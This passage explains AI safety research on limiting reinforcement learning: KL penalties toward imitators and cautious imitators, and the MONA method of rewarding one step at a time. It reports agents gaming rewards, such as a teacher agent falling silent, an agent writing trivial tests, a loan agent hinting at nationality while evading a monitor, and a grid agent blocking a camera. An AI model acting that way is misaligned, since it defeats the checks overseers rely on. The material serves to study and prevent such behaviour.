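nats, a nat being the unit of KL divergence when the logarithms are natural. The price is the same whether the plan is to write in rhyme or to empty the firm's bank account. If β is 0.1, a plan worth 1.4 points more than the imitator's average is enough to cover it. The agent also pays only once. Over 10,000 tokens, 13.9 nats comes to about 0.001 per token, which would look negligible to a developer who monitored only that average.

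### Why a better imitator barely helps

This matters more if even a good imitator gives terrible plans some probability. Cohen and colleagues argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that a careful imitator has to, because it can't rule out that people would behave strangely in a situation it has never seen.

They prove this for an ideal predictor that uses the universal prior, which favours short programs. Any program that describes how the clerk behaves can be given a few extra lines, so that it describes the same behaviour until an invoice arrives in a currency the firm has never dealt with, and then does whatever earns the most reward. If the extra lines take Δ bits, the altered program starts with 2^(−Δ) of the original's weight. The two programs make identical predictions until that invoice arrives, so no earlier record of the clerk can reduce the altered program's weight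 relative to the original's.

When the invoice does arrive, the imitator therefore still gives some weight to pure reward-seeking, and an RL agent can adopt that behaviour at a total cost of at most

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) \le \Delta \ln 2$$

If Δ were 20, this would again be 13.9 nats. The real figure would be larger, because the added lines must specify the reward, the unprecedented event and a search for a good plan. But it doesn't depend on how trustworthy the clerk is, and her good record barely raises it. More data only removes the simplest kinds of new event from those still to come, and Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest one left grows extraordinarily slowly.

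An agent can stay close to an imitator without staying close to the person being imitated. For example, an imitator can match a clerk who never steals very closely and still give theft a tiny probability. An agent that stays close to that imitator may occasionally steal, and its divergence from the clerk is then infinite.

The researchers tested part of this on Mixtral-8x7B, a base model. An agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and a separate copy of Mixtral played the student. The agent earned more reward when the student's replies sounded more positive. Over the whole conversation, the agent could depart from the base model by at most 10 nats in some runs and 20 in others.

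With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing. An empty reply from the student counted as neutral and earned half marks, which was apparently better than risking a negative one. The agent used most of its budget on the first few silences, after which more silence was likely under the base model itself. It also removed blank lines to fit in more replies. With 10 nats, the agent stayed silent less consistently.

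A budget of 10 nats lets an agent adopt a pattern that has a probability of about 1 in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real teachers would keep ignoring a student who had just written "I didn't want to bother you." When another model compared the transcripts, it rated the base model's teacher above the 20-nat agent's 89% of the time. The effect didn't weaken in longer conversations.

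The experiment supports the claim that RL can find simple, inhuman behaviour within a fairly tight budget. But it doesn't show a model waiting for an unprecedented event, and the behaviour RL found, silence, is far less serious than a catastrophe. The theorem also describes an ideal predictor that no one can run, and real networks may give a terrible plan much more or much less probability than that predictor does.

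As a remedy, Cohen and colleagues propose measuring the penalty relative to their cautious imitator, which asks for help when plausible accounts of the demonstrator conflict. If the true account is among them and rules out theft, the imitator gives theft a probability of zero, so the penalty for theft is infinite. More generally, an agent within a given distance of the cautious imitator is also within that distance of the demonstrator.

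The drawback is that the agent must sometimes stop and ask someone to act, and it may never become as capable as RL could make it. The researchers expect "decently-superhuman performance" at best. Nobody has a practical version yet, and Cohen and colleagues hesitate to replace the list of accounts with a group of networks when a catastrophe is possible.

### Rewarding one step at a time

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduces myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA). This method stops RL from teaching plans whose early steps make sense only because of a later payoff that no person foresaw. It does this without keeping the agent close to an imitator.

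Ordinary RL reinforces an action for everything that follows from it. MONA reinforces the action aₜ in situation sₜ only for

$$r_{MONA}(s_t,a_t) = r^I(s_t,a_t) + r^A(s_t,a_t)$$

where the first term is the immediate reward and the second is an overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to prepare for the future, but only in ways that the overseer recognises as preparation.

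In a hypothetical example, an agent writes tests for a program and then writes the program. The overseer rates an easy set of tests and a thorough set equally, at 0.9, because all the tests are correct. The agent's program then scores 1.0 on the easy tests and 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary RL adds the rewards from both steps, so it favours the easy tests by 1.9 to 1.5. MONA uses only the overseer's rating for the first step, which is 0.9 for both sets, so training doesn't push the agent towards easy tests even though the overseer missed the problem.

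Farquhar and colleagues ran a real version of this with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model. The agent trained with ordinary RL learned to write tests that were trivial to pass. It earned more reward than the MONA agent, but its programs did worse on separate, high-quality tests.

In their second setting, an agent assessed loan applications. It first rewrote each application, with a penalty for mentioning nationality, and then decided using only the rewritten text. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary RL, the agent learned to hint at nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with suspicion. The monitor caught almost none of this. The MONA agent didn't learn to hint at nationality,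 and it scored about as well as possible without knowing it.

The third setting was a simple grid world in which an agent earned a reward for pushing boxes into a hole. A camera was supposed to end the task after one box. Agents that optimised over many steps learned to block the camera and push in a second box, while the MONA agent pushed in only one. With less accurate approval, the MONA agent had to look further ahead to do the task well, but the researchers could still find a configuration that avoided the cheating.

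Approval has to be based on what the overseer expects to happen, not on what happens. In the loan task, Farquhar and colleagues tried replacing the overseer's judgement with the results of letting a frozen model finish the job. The agent learned to hint at nationality again, because the hints improved the frozen model's decisions. An imitator of a careful person could supply the approval for an agent like the invoice checker, but it would have to judge each step before seeing the step's results.

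MONA also does not prevent cheating that takes only one step, such as writing a program that recognises the tests and prints the expected answers. Developers therefore have to make each step small enough for someone to judge. MONA does not remove bad habits from the model's earlier training either.

Of the four limits, MONA mainly protects people's ability to follow the agent's plans. The agent's skill at single steps can still rise well above a person's, because recognising a good step is often easier than thinking of one. Farquhar and colleagues expect that MONA could outperform imitation learning in this way, but that it would miss strategies like AlphaGo's Move 37, whose value no human overseer could have predicted.

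They did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating, and that the rest did limited harm. Both conditions become harder to meet as agents grow more capable. Training against a monitor adds to the difficulty, because ordinary RL can teach an agent to hide from the monitor, as the loan agent did.
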